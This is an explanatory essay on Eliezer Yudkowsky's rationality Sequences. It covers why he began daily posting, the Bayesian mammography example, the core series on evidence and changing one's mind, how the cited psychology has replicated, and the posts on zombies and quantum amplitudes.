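# Yudkowsky's rationality Sequences on Overcoming Bias, 2007 to 2008

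## How the daily posts began and what they were for

The Sequences are several hundred blog posts about human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. They cover subjects including probability, the psychology of error, evolution, consciousness, quantum physics and ethics, and the later posts rely heavily on the earlier ones. Most of them first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts moved to Less Wrong, a new community site, in 2009.

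Yudkowsky's main work was in artificial intelligence. He is self-taught and never attended college (John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Scientific American). In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "Singularity" is the hypothetical moment when machines smarter than people begin to drive technological change faster than anyone can foresee. He called the institute's central problem Friendly AI, meaning how to design a very capable AI so that its effects are good by human values. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated this as a problem for engineers to solve through the machine's goals and architecture. He later judged that he had been slow to feel the danger. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008),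 he recalled noticing the problem in 2001 but not calling a halt, because he had no gut sense that nature was allowed to kill him.

Hanson, who taught at George Mason University and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. He and Yudkowsky were its main authors. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists twenty-one contributors from an early snapshot of the blog, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reader who blogged as nameandnature (2008) quoted the blog's statement of purpose, which was that people who know the common patterns of error and self-deception might work around them, or "build social structures for smarter groups".

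### Biases, two kinds of rationality, and Bayes's theorem

The bias in the blog's title is cognitive bias, the human tendency to make mistakes in a predictable direction. Psychologists trace many such mistakes to heuristics, quick methods of judgment that usually work. For example, when people are asked whether R appears more often as the first or third letter of English words, most choose the first. R is more common as the third letter, but words that begin with R are easier to recall, and people judge frequency by ease of recall. Yudkowsky cited the same habit in judgments of danger in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). People in one early study thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many.

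Yudkowsky used "rationality" for two skills. Epistemic rationality is the systematic pursuit of accurate beliefs. The *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* summaries on Less Wrong define instrumental rationality as "systematic methods of making the world more like we would like it to be". Probability theory supplies the ideal for epistemic rationality, and decision theory supplies it for instrumental rationality. Yudkowsky wrote much more about epistemic rationality in the posts, and he relied on Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, more than on any other part of probability theory.

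In an earlier essay, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, Yudkowsky taught the theorem through a medical problem. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who do not. Readers had to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

Take 10,000 such women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 do not have cancer, but 9.6% of them, about 950, test positive anyway. That makes 1,030 positive tests, of which 80 belong to women with cancer, and 80 divided by 1,030 is about 7.8%. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

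P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

The 1% is the prior, the probability one should assign to cancer before the test, and the 7.8% is the posterior, the probability after a positive result. A positive result is about 8.3 times as likely from a woman with cancer as from a woman without it (80% versus 9.6%), and this ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 8.3 gives new odds of 8.3 to 99, or about one woman in thirteen.

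In the studies Yudkowsky cites, only around 15% of doctors get the problem right. Most answer between 70% and 80%, because they confuse the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test, and ignore the fact that only 1% of the women have cancer. Yudkowsky's point is that evidence adjusts an existing belief rather than replacing it. If only one woman in a million had the disease, a woman who tested positive on a similar test would have roughly a one in a hundred thousand chance of having it.

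Doctors do better when the problem gives counts of women instead of percentages, but even then only 46% get the right answer. Yudkowsky also relays a report that people taught Bayesian reasoning find it very hard to learn and forget it soon after the tutoring ends. These findings were discouraging for someone who would soon try to improve strangers' reasoning through his writing.

### A post a day

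Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias from its first week, but infrequently at first. The archive of his posts has nine entries between November 22, 2006 and January 20, 2007. By the next summer he had sped up, with six entries between July 28 and August 4, 2007. That August he decided to publish one post every day.

In a September post called *Why I'm Blooking*, Yudkowsky explained why he posted daily. He had what he called "writer's molasses", meaning that the words came, but very slowly. A single paper took him four months of full-time work, though he could write emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that when he thought of something as a Document, he kept rereading and adjusting old sentences instead of writing new ones. A daily deadline left no time for that. He tried to limit each post to an hour, or to three, and published it unpolished. In early September he had to prepare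 two talks for the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and expected to have to stop blogging. He kept up both, but slept and exercised less.

Yudkowsky wanted to write a "blook", a book made from blog posts. He planned to use the posts as raw material and readers' comments as early feedback, then edit the result into chapters later, though he was careful to promise nothing. One commenter doubted the method, citing an economist's blog-like book that the commenter considered the economist's worst. The method did at least overcome Yudkowsky's slowness. On his web page about the posts, he dates the daily writing from August 2007 to May 2009, calls the experiment "a smashing success" and puts the readership at around a quarter of a million page views a month.

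### How posts became series

The best account of how the posts came to be grouped is in a post where Yudkowsky apologized for being late. He had planned to publish "Fake Utility Functions" at the end of October 2007. A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, so an agent can choose the action with the best expected score. Yudkowsky kept meeting people who believed they had found the one simple function that would make an artificial superintelligence safe to switch on, and he wanted to explain why they were wrong.

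With each attempt, he found something he had to explain first. He wanted an example of people misjudging what a simple goal implies, and chose group selectionism, the mistaken belief among some biologists that evolution readily favors whatever is good for the group. He then had to introduce evolution, which took several posts. He also needed evolutionary psychology to show that human wants do not reduce to one principle, and the halo effect, the habit of letting one good quality color one's view of all the others, to show why people fall for such principles anyway. About thirty posts later, on December 6, he published *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007), which lists these detours and puts off the promised post by one more day. He blamed "underestimated inferential distances", meaning that he had expected fewer steps between what his readers knew and what he wanted to tell them.

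By December 2008 Yudkowsky was calling such runs of posts "sequences". The index on the Less Wrong wiki, which dates only from March 2009, became the permanent list of them. Four eventually got the label "core": Map and Territory (on belief and evidence), Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions (on explanations that explain nothing), How to Actually Change Your Mind, and Reductionism. The long series on quantum physics, which Yudkowsky wrote partly to teach how to choose between scientific theories, was not one of the four. About half of all the posts ended up in a series, and a few in more than one.

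Yudkowsky wrote "The Halo Effect" and "Affective Death Spirals" as groundwork for a post about programming a superintelligence. The index later put them under How to Actually Change Your Mind, which obscures this origin because newcomers read them there as general advice about not getting carried away. He said he would have had to write most of this groundwork eventually, so the AI post may have affected the order of the posts more than their content.

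### What Yudkowsky wanted from his readers

Yudkowsky stated his purpose most plainly after eighteen months of daily posts, in *...And Say No More Of It* (February 9, 2009). He told readers that he had spent years trying to launch a movement around the Singularity directly, and that "it just wasn't getting traction". One idea behind his blogging was therefore to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. He called this one of the simpler of his "many ulterior motives". He thought it would fail unless he served his stated purpose faithfully for its own sake and accepted that many of the people he trained would never join him. At his request, Less Wrong would open with a two-month ban on discussing Friendly AI.

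A commenter objected that this could not work even in principle, because a person can maximize only one thing and any step taken for the hidden goal sacrifices some of the open one. Yudkowsky replied that the argument assumed perfect reasoners. He suggested that imperfect reasoners can do worse at reaching a goal by aiming straight at it. He also had a practical case in mind. People who cared about rationality could hand out flyers or hold events and feel useful, while people who cared about Friendly AI tended to find all such preliminary work dull compared with building the AI, even though by their own standards the flyers served both causes.

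He had explained the purpose of the effort a day earlier. He argued that human values exist only in human brains, and that if something more powerful came along without them, nearly everything worth having in the future would be lost. He thought a correctly designed AI was the safest way to prevent this, though it would be difficult to build. Designing one was an unsolved research problem that people would have to work on with ordinary human reasoning, so they needed to reason well. He called this both the purpose and the source of his art of rationality.

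That spring, in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that "after years of bogging down" at the institute he threw up his hands and turned to creating rationalists. He argued that this work could also help other causes. Atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana, for example, also need listeners who can face an inconvenient fact, so all such causes could share the teaching material and the people it trained.

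*Go Forth and Create the Art!* (April 2009) explains where the techniques came from. Yudkowsky wrote that he had developed them in his own projects, so other people might find them less useful. He said this was also why the posts had so much on explaining the mind in terms of simpler parts. He thought anyone who sets out to improve human thinking meets the same temptations he did in AI research: explanations of the mind that explain nothing, mysterious words treated as answers, and the one brilliant idea that solves everything. He hoped his readers would at least recognize these. He conceded that he had neglected instrumental rationality, and he keenly felt the lack of material on akrasia (failing to do what one judges best) and on getting groups to work together.

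All of this dates from February to April 2009, and he doesn't say in any of it when the recruiting idea first came to him. "I threw up my hands" could describe August 2007 or the planning of Less Wrong more than a year later. Yudkowsky was also explaining why he began a blog that had since done well, so his account may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. His own 2006 chapter, which covers this bias, describes an experiment in which volunteers judged whether a city should have foreseen a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that it had happened, 57% found the city negligent, and the figure was still 56% when volunteers were explicitly warned about hindsight bias.

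The chapter does show that the concern was older than the daily posts. The draft is dated August 31, 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote it for a book on global catastrophes that also included his companion chapter on AI. He argued that people probably underestimate the risk of extinction because no one has lived through one. He also argued that vivid, detailed stories of safety persuade more than they should, since each added detail is one more thing that has to go right. But he was writing for people who assess risks and did not propose to train a new audience.

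*Why I'm Blooking* is harder to reconcile with the later account. A reader had asked why he was posting, and Yudkowsky cited writing speed and the book. The post mentions AI only as the subject of the conference that nearly broke his schedule. This omission is weaker evidence against the later account than it might seem, because he later said he had planned to keep quiet about his cause, on the grounds that a writer who talks too much about his cause fails at writing about rationality. In February 2009 he said he had deliberately left his own cause out of an earlier post on having something to protect.

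*Fake Fake Utility Functions* is better evidence, since Yudkowsky wrote it at the time and was not trying to explain how the posts began. He describes the post he was working toward as one of many "relevant to my AI work, with plenty more scheduled". So by the autumn of 2007 he was planning posts on AI and writing a good deal of general material to support them. One commenter noticed the shift and wondered whether he had liked the blog better when it was only about overcoming bias. A year later, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky told Hanson that whole sequences, including the one on the nature of morality, had been about the single point that programmers must not write their own favorite values into a Friendly AI.

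Other descriptions from those years treat his interests in rationality and AI as separate. The author biography for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, written while he was still blogging with Hanson, describes his work as decision theory for machines that can rewrite their own code, and calls human rationality "a secondary focus". On his home page he said he wore more than one hat, one for rationality and one for AI. In October 2008 nameandnature recommended the posts even to people who thought the Singularity was silly. That recommendation is consistent with Yudkowsky keeping his cause in the background, but also with his having no recruiting plan yet.

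Dated sources firmly support the claims that AI shaped Yudkowsky's writing from autumn 2007 at the latest and that his worry about bad reasoning in the face of extinction goes back at least to 2006. It is plausible, given the years of failure he describes, that he began the daily posts in August 2007 to gain recruits, but the evidence for this is what he said in 2009. At the time, he said he was doing it because he wrote too slowly and wanted a book.

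## Evidence, explanation and changing one's mind: the posts from 2007 on

Three of the four core series are about how to reach accurate beliefs: Map and Territory, Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions, and How to Actually Change Your Mind. Yudkowsky did not write them in that order. He posted the main rule of the second series in August 2007 and the definition of evidence on September 22, and some posts in the third series date from October 2008 and March 2009.

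### Map and Territory

*What is Evidence?* uses an untied shoelace to explain how a person's beliefs (the map) come to match the world (the territory). Light bounces off the lace into the eye, the retina signals the brain, and the brain builds a picture of an untied lace. Had the lace been tied, the light would have been different, and so would the belief. Yudkowsky calls this dependence entanglement (not the quantum kind), and it makes the light evidence about the lace. A machine that beeps at winning and losing lottery numbers alike is useless because its beep doesn't depend on whether the number wins.

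A belief that someone would hold whatever happened carries no information about the world. Yudkowsky compares it to a blind retina, which ends up in the same state whatever light falls on it. He also concludes that accurate beliefs should spread among honest people who trust each other, and he is suspicious of anyone who claims to have reasons they cannot share. This second conclusion is less secure, because a person may have seen something that left no trace, and a listener who has only their word for it has weaker evidence than they do.

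*The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* argues that people can allow for errors in their own thinking, just as they can allow for optical illusions. A mouse can see, but it cannot allow for an illusion because it doesn't know that it has a visual cortex. Yudkowsky's example of an error in thinking is a man in an online chatroom who expected no nuclear war for a hundred years. When Yudkowsky asked why so long, the man answered, "Pure hope." Yudkowsky's test is to imagine a billion worlds, some of which have a nuclear war. Hopeful people will not be concentrated in the peaceful ones, so the man's hope is not evidence about whether war will happen. Once he sees this, he can deliberately lower his confidence. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that hopeful people may work harder and so make war less likely, but he replies that one person's optimism cannot reduce the chance of war by nearly as much as it shifted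 his belief.

One commenter found this circular, since we know how eyes and brains work only by reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that seeing a shoelace produces good beliefs even without a theory of vision, and that he was describing a deliberate kind of rationality added to that. A more practical doubt is whether people can make such corrections, since knowing that one's judgment is biased does not tell one how far to adjust it. In the flood experiment that Yudkowsky had described in 2006, an explicit warning about hindsight bias barely changed people's verdicts.

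### Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions

Yudkowsky wanted beliefs to "pay rent" by telling the people who hold them what to expect. Two people may argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it, but if both expect to find the same tree on the ground and the same noise on a hidden recorder, they disagree only about the word "sound". Beliefs can also be about things other than experiences, as long as they help predict experiences. For example, the height of a building and the strength of gravity are not experiences, but they can be used to predict when a dropped bowling ball will land. From 120 meters, the fall takes √(2 × 120 / 9.8) seconds, so one expects to hear a crash after about five ticks of the clock.

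A commenter recognized this rule as verificationism, an early twentieth-century philosophical doctrine that ties the truth of a claim to the observations it predicts. Critics had long pointed out that the doctrine fits badly with the idea that science discovers how the world is. Yudkowsky replied that he took truth to be correspondence with the world, and that many truths may have no observable consequences, but no one can pick them out from the far larger number of falsehoods that also have none. On this reading, the rule is about which claims deserve attention, so the objection mostly doesn't apply. Pure mathematics is a harder case, and commenters disagreed about what experience a theorem predicts.

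If a belief makes predictions, probability theory limits what its owner may do with the results. The rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E, is:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The left side is one's current confidence in H, and the right side is the average of the two confidences one might have after checking whether E is true, each weighted by how likely it is. If H is true, E is either true or false, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E), and each of those terms is a conditional probability times the probability of its condition.

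In the mammography problem, the average chance of cancer after the test, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the 1% chance before it. A positive result, which 10.3% of the women get, raises the chance to 7.8%. Of every 10,000 women, 8,970 test negative and 20 of those have cancer, so a negative result lowers the chance to 0.22%. The weighted average is 0.103 × 7.8% + 0.897 × 0.22%, or about 1%. A woman waiting for her result has about a 90% chance of testing negative, which would lower her risk by less than one percentage point, while a positive result would raise it by nearly seven.

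People can often predict which way their confidence will probably move, but the average change they should expect is zero. A commenter raised a puzzle about a cable repairman who is equally likely to arrive at any time between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. At 8, the chance of an afternoon visit is one half. He probably won't have come by 9, and the chance will then have risen to 4/7, which seems like a predictable increase. But there is a one in eight chance that he will have come by then, which reduces the chance of an afternoon visit to zero. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 7/8 × 4/7, which is still one half.

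Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be innocent. Spee met many accused women and so heard both arguments, while someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one and might have found it reasonable. Under probability theory, an accuser can treat calm as a sign of guilt only if fear counts in the woman's favor. Yudkowsky adds that this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

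#### Phlogiston and emergence

Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that escaped from things as they burned. They thought that ash was what remained, and that a flame in a closed jar went out because the air could hold no more phlogiston. *Fake Causality* argues that the chemists fitted phlogiston to each result after seeing it, and that the theory could have explained any other result just as well.

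Yudkowsky uses an image from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to explain why this felt like knowledge. Each soldier in a line can work out how many there are by adding a running count from the front, another from the back, and one for himself. If the soldiers passed on their totals instead, they would count the same men twice. Similarly, the heat of a fire may raise one's belief in phlogiston, but one cannot then use that belief to claim that phlogiston predicted the heat. Because people don't keep the two directions apart, Yudkowsky recommends predicting something that has not happened yet.

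A commenter on *Fake Causality* defended the chemists, arguing that phlogiston should have had mass and that chemists abandoned the theory because that prediction failed. If this is right, the theory was less empty than Yudkowsky made it out to be, and his complaint applies more to some uses of phlogiston than to the theory as a whole.

He then criticized a term in current use, "emergence", which usually means that the behavior of a whole system arises from the interactions of many simple parts. In *The Futility of Emergence*, he accepts the statement that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, because there is a detailed theory of those interactions. But he objects to "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as an explanation by itself, because someone who accepts it can predict nothing new about minds. He suggests deleting "emergent" from such a sentence, or replacing it with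 "magic", and checking whether anything is lost.

When a commenter offered superconductivity as an example of emergence, Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity was emergent too. *Is Emergence Magic?* complains that he attacked weak versions of the idea and ignored its leading proponents. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, had set aside two senses of the word. In the first, emergent properties are material properties that don't follow from low-level physics, which hardly anyone has believed in since the nineteenth century. In the second, they are properties that a whole has and its parts lack, which are so common that even file cabinets have them. Chalmers looked for a useful sense in between. The complaint about Yudkowsky's scholarship is fair, but "intelligence is emergent" still doesn't explain intelligence.

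*Say Not "Complexity"* gives the plainest version of the warning for AI researchers. Yudkowsky had asked Marcello, a young mathematician who later worked with him, how an AI might discover how to solve a Rubik's Cube. When Marcello began to say that the AI would need "complexity", Yudkowsky stopped him because the word skipped the step they were trying to work out. They later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached something they didn't understand, as in "X magically does Y", so that the gap stayed visible. Yudkowsky thought the pressure to hide such gaps was strong in universities and worse in AI startups, whose founders would otherwise have to admit that they didn't know how to build an AI.

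"Emergence" has since returned to AI in a more definite sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts that some researchers use it for abilities that appear suddenly and unexpectedly as a model and its training data grow. This claim passes Yudkowsky's test because plotting ability against size could show no jump and prove it wrong, but it doesn't explain how the model does anything. The same models count against part of his advice, because their builders didn't first find a mechanism for every step marked "magic". They trained networks to predict the next word and, to many people's surprise, got working code and factual recall.

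#### The 2-4-6 task

People also fail to look for results that would prove them wrong. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three, wrote down their reasons, and heard after each set whether it fitted. They could test as many sets as they liked and were asked to announce the rule only when they felt sure. The rule was that the numbers go up. Six of the 29 students (21%) got it right at their first announcement, and according to *Positive Bias*, later studies have found about the same rate.

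Most people who guessed "up by two each time" tried sets like 8-10-12, heard yes, and announced their guess. They needed to try a set their guess ruled out, such as 20-23-26. Testing cases one expects to fit is often a sensible way to start, but this task is unusually hard for people who do that. Every set that goes up by two also fits the true rule, which is that the numbers go up, so these tests could never expose the mistake. They could have exposed it if the true rule had been narrower than the guess.

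Yudkowsky admitted that he missed the trick when he first read about it, although he had read a great deal about confirmation bias. He thought the habit worked below the level of words and had to be retrained through practice, which is hard to teach in blog posts.

### How to Actually Change Your Mind

The third series is about beliefs that people want to keep. In *The Bottom Line*, one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever arguer. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign in favor of box B. The reasons may all be true, but they didn't influence the conclusion, which depends only on which owner paid the arguer more. A curious person lists the signs for both boxes before writing down a probability.

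Yudkowsky applies this to a driver whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons not to have them repaired. However good those reasons sound, the driver's safety depends on the real rule behind the conclusion, "Never repair anything expensive". To use the idea, one asks what actually settled a conclusion and whether different facts would have changed it. If not, one starts again with a blank page and lists the evidence on both sides. The discussion of *Against the Bottom Line* adds a useful check, which is to ask whether people who choose conclusions by the same method tend to do well, whether that method is consulting the driver's manual, their mother or a Ouija board. Yudkowsky warns against using this to dismiss opponents, since a paid arguer may still be right.

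A milder version of the same fault is to demand more evidence for unwelcome claims. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich said that people ask whether they *can* believe what they like and whether they *must* believe what they don't. In another of Wason's puzzles, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one experiment with it, people who found the rule threatening tested it better than those who found it agreeable. So people often have the skill to test a claim but don't use it. One remedy is to imagine that a study had come out the other way and ask whether its flaws would still seem serious.

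Admiration can make all this worse. *Affective Death Spirals* describes how a person who loves a theory uses it to explain more and more events and feels each explanation as another confirmation. Yudkowsky's example is a devoted Communist who ends up seeing the wisdom of Marx in every hamburger. The halo effect adds to this, and he compares the result to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom sets off fewer than one more on average and runs away if it sets off more than one. In the next post, he recommends splitting the great idea into separate claims and judging each one alone, requiring separate evidence for each further benefit, and thinking through how the idea would produce its results. He advises against hunting for faults just to cool one's enthusiasm.

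*Leave a Line of Retreat*, from February 2008, describes a different approach for possibilities that people are afraid to consider. It grew out of a conversation with a woman who rejected cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, because she thought the soul would not stay with the body. Yudkowsky suggested that she imagine there were no souls and work out what she would do then, before asking whether it was true. Similarly, someone afraid of losing a job can calculate how long their savings would last and look at what other jobs are available before estimating the chance of being laid off.

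A commenter on the *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat* thread objected that imagining another reality is no argument for it. Yudkowsky didn't offer it as an argument, since he meant people to weigh the evidence afterwards. But he ends by asking how many religious people would keep their faith if they could accurately picture a world without God, and he clearly expected the exercise to move them away from religion.

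For beliefs that resist all this, *Crisis of Faith* (October 2008) proposes a longer effort. Its starting point is that many people, including distinguished scientists, hold beliefs whose flaws a ten-year-old could point out on first hearing them. A reader's notes from the same week, *Creating a Crisis*, list the warning signs:

- one has held the belief for a long time
- a cloud of familiar arguments and refutations surrounds it
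- one has put time, money or public declarations into it
- it has emotional consequences
- it has become part of one's personality

Yudkowsky advises setting aside several uninterrupted hours, preparing a line of retreat, and thinking about the most painful points instead of rehearsing objections one has already answered. The crisis is real only if one could end up either keeping or abandoning the belief. One commenter said the process took them far longer than hours. Another pointed out that ten-year-olds who believe silly things usually still believe them at eleven, so looking with fresh eyes is not the hard part. One has to notice the attachment first, and the list of signs probably helps more with that than the example of the ten-year-old.

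### How the psychology has held up

Yudkowsky wrote before psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale and finding that many did not give the same results. The posts in How to Actually Change Your Mind rely on several of these earlier studies, which have held up to very different degrees.

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s have held up best. People judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they agreed with the actors about a third of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated this with 210 people in Switzerland and again found that 33% of answers were wrong, or 25% when they paid for correct ones. However, Bond and Smith's 1996 review of 133 such studies found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Yudkowsky's advice to speak up, because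 a single dissenter makes it much easier for others to disagree, still has good support.

Some forms of priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to the next, have replicated better than others. Doyen and colleagues (2012) could not reproduce the famous finding that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly, except when the experimenters expected it. Yudkowsky's main post on priming used better-supported examples. People who have just seen "water" recognize "drink" as a word faster, and an arbitrary number pulls people's later estimates toward it, an effect called anchoring. Klein and colleagues (2014) tested thirteen effects on more than 6,000 people and reproduced anchoring very strongly, but could not reproduce two kinds of social priming. The evidence therefore still supports the advice to make one's own estimate before hearing anyone else's, but not broad claims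 that incidental words change behavior.

Daniel Gilbert's theory that people automatically believe whatever they understand, and reject it only with further effort, has held up less well. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people read crime reports in which red text marked false statements. Those who also had to watch for certain digits recommended about eleven years in prison when the false details made the crime worse and about six when they made it milder. Undistracted readers recommended nearly the same sentence in both cases. But Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found that the effect disappeared when knowing a statement was false gave people useful information, so the claim that we believe everything we're told is too strong. Distracted people do mix up true and false statements, though, so it is still wise not to read doubtful material while busy.

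The weakest evidence is the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which Muzafer Sherif's team divided 22 boys at a summer camp into two groups that soon became enemies. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry described a 1953 attempt that Sherif called off after the boys refused to turn on each other and suspected the staff of manipulating them. Perry also argued that the staff stirred up the conflict in 1954. Rivalry between groups is real, but one camp of 22 boys cannot show that it arises so easily.

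These results matter for Yudkowsky's account of why people go wrong, and so for which remedies are likely to work. They don't affect the definition of evidence or conservation of expected evidence, which rest on logic and probability.

### How much of it was new

Very little of this material was original. The rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is also called the law of total expectation, according to Less Wrong's own reference page, and is standard in probability textbooks. The message-passing in the phlogiston post is Pearl's, and the advice to ask what a theory forbids is close to Karl Popper's. Yudkowsky credited Pearl and Wason, but he cited philosophers much less often. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, wrote that this hid how closely the posts agreed with existing academic work. He argued that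 some readers would think Yudkowsky more original than he was, and others would mistake ordinary views for the eccentricities of a website.

Defenders of the posts usually say that Yudkowsky's contribution was to bring existing ideas together and explain them. This seems right as a defense of the posts' value. Few textbooks connect a shoelace, a witch trial and a squealing brake to the same few facts about probability, and most people who would benefit from Pearl's book on Bayesian networks will never open it. The missing references were still a drawback, because readers who don't know where an idea came from also don't learn the objections to it. For example, psychologists had explained by the late 1980s when testing positive examples is a good strategy, but Yudkowsky's 2007 post on the 2-4-6 task leaves this out.

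## Reductionism, consciousness and quantum physics: the posts of spring 2008

Yudkowsky wrote most of the Reductionism series, the last of the four core series, in March and early April 2008. It applies the distinction between map and territory to old philosophical problems such as free will and consciousness. The quantum physics series, which began on April 9, develops many of the same ideas further.

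### Reductionism

An engineer designing an airliner uses a model of the air flowing over its wings, and could never calculate its flight quark by quark. Yudkowsky thought engineers need such models because of their own limits, not because of anything about airliners. In *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, his guide to these posts, he writes that people describe the universe at many levels, but that the universe itself, as far as anyone can tell, has only the level of fundamental physics. On this view, wings are real but follow only the laws that govern their particles.

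Believing that the extra levels exist in the world is one case of the mind projection fallacy. Yudkowsky took this term from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who used it for mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world. Yudkowsky's simplest example is the covers of old science fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. A woman's attractiveness depends on how human brains respond to her, but the artists seem to have thought of it as something in her that any creature would notice.

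Probability is a less obvious case. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, should give heads a probability of 50%, even though the coin favors one side. A friend who has watched it land heads 90 times in 100 should say about 90%. Both are right, because each probability describes what the person giving it knows.

Yudkowsky also thought that some questions should be "dissolved" rather than answered. People who argued about whether Pluto is a planet agreed about its size and orbit, yet they felt that something remained to be settled. He explained this feeling with two simple neural networks for sorting objects. In one network, the units for color, shape and other features connect directly to each other. In the other, they connect only to a central unit that represents the category. With ten features, the direct design needs 45 connections and the central one needs ten,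 so a brain might well use something like the central design. But the central unit's value can remain unsettled even when every feature is known, and a person with such a brain would feel that a question was still open.

Yudkowsky asked readers, as an exercise, to explain why people think they have free will, without first deciding whether they do. In his own answer that June, he argued that a mind choosing between actions has to imagine the result of each one, so it labels them all as possible, even if physics allows only one. He thought people mistake this label for a fact about the world.

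Explaining why people believe something doesn't usually show that they are wrong. Yudkowsky's earlier explanation of why someone believes a shoelace is untied includes the shoelace, whereas the explanation of the Pluto dispute needs no further fact about whether Pluto is a planet. Consciousness is harder to treat like the Pluto dispute, because an explanation of why people say they have experiences seems to leave out the experiences.

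### The argument against zombies

David Chalmers built a well-known argument on this gap. A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Chalmers sees no contradiction in such a being. He concludes that the physical facts alone don't settle whether anyone is conscious, so consciousness must be a further fact about the world. In *The World*, an introduction for the book edition of the posts, Rob Bensinger points out that this claim is weaker than traditional dualism, in which souls break the laws of physics.

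In a post on April 4, Yudkowsky asked why Chalmers's zombie twin writes books about consciousness. The twin types the same sentences as Chalmers, but no experience causes it to. Since the physics is the same in our world, experience would not cause the real Chalmers to write them either, and his books would be right about consciousness only by an amazing coincidence. Yudkowsky concluded that whatever makes people say "I think therefore I am" also moves their lips, and so must be part of ordinary physical cause and effect.

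Some readers objected that a giant lookup table, with a stored reply to every possible remark, could talk about consciousness without being conscious. Yudkowsky answered by asking how the right replies got into the table. If someone worked them out by simulating a conscious person, he argued, that person's consciousness causes what the table prints.

Chalmers replied in a comment under the post. He accepted that zombies are possible but did not accept epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects, and he said Yudkowsky had argued only against the latter. One alternative is that experience affects the brain, and something else has the same effects in the zombie world. Another is Russellian monism, which starts from the idea that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself. If experience belongs to this inner nature, it helps to cause the books.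 A zombie world would have the same structure with a different inner nature.

This objection is right, and Yudkowsky's argument defeats at most one of the three views. But some of the coincidence remains, because if zombies would write the same books, whatever they lack makes no difference to the books' content. A defender of Chalmers can answer that a letter's author caused it even if someone else might have written the same words. Bensinger cites a survey in which 56.5% of English-speaking philosophers accepted physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and 27.1% rejected it. Most thought zombies impossible, but they disagreed about why the argument for them fails. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore common, but few philosophers would think his post proved it.

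### The experiment with mirrors

Yudkowsky began the quantum series five days later. He treated the equations of quantum theory as describing something real, and warned readers that not all physicists do. He also thought teachers made the subject harder by presenting it as mysterious.

*Configurations and Amplitude* describes an apparatus that receives one photon at a time. At a half-silvered mirror, A, light can turn toward mirror B or go straight on to mirror C. These ordinary mirrors direct both paths to a second half-silvered mirror, D, from which the light can go to Detector 1 or Detector 2.

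Quantum theory assigns each possibility an amplitude, which is a complex number, meaning that it can include i, the square root of −1. In Yudkowsky's version, one multiplies the amplitude by i whenever the light turns a corner and by 1 whenever it goes straight through. The starting amplitude is −1. The path through B turns twice before reaching D, which gives −1 × i × i = 1. The path through C turns once, which gives −1 × 1 × i = −i. At D, each path splits again:

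| | To Detector 1 | To Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 × i = i | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Through C | −i × 1 = −i | −i × i = 1 |
| Total | 0 | 2 |
| Squared length | 0 | 4 |

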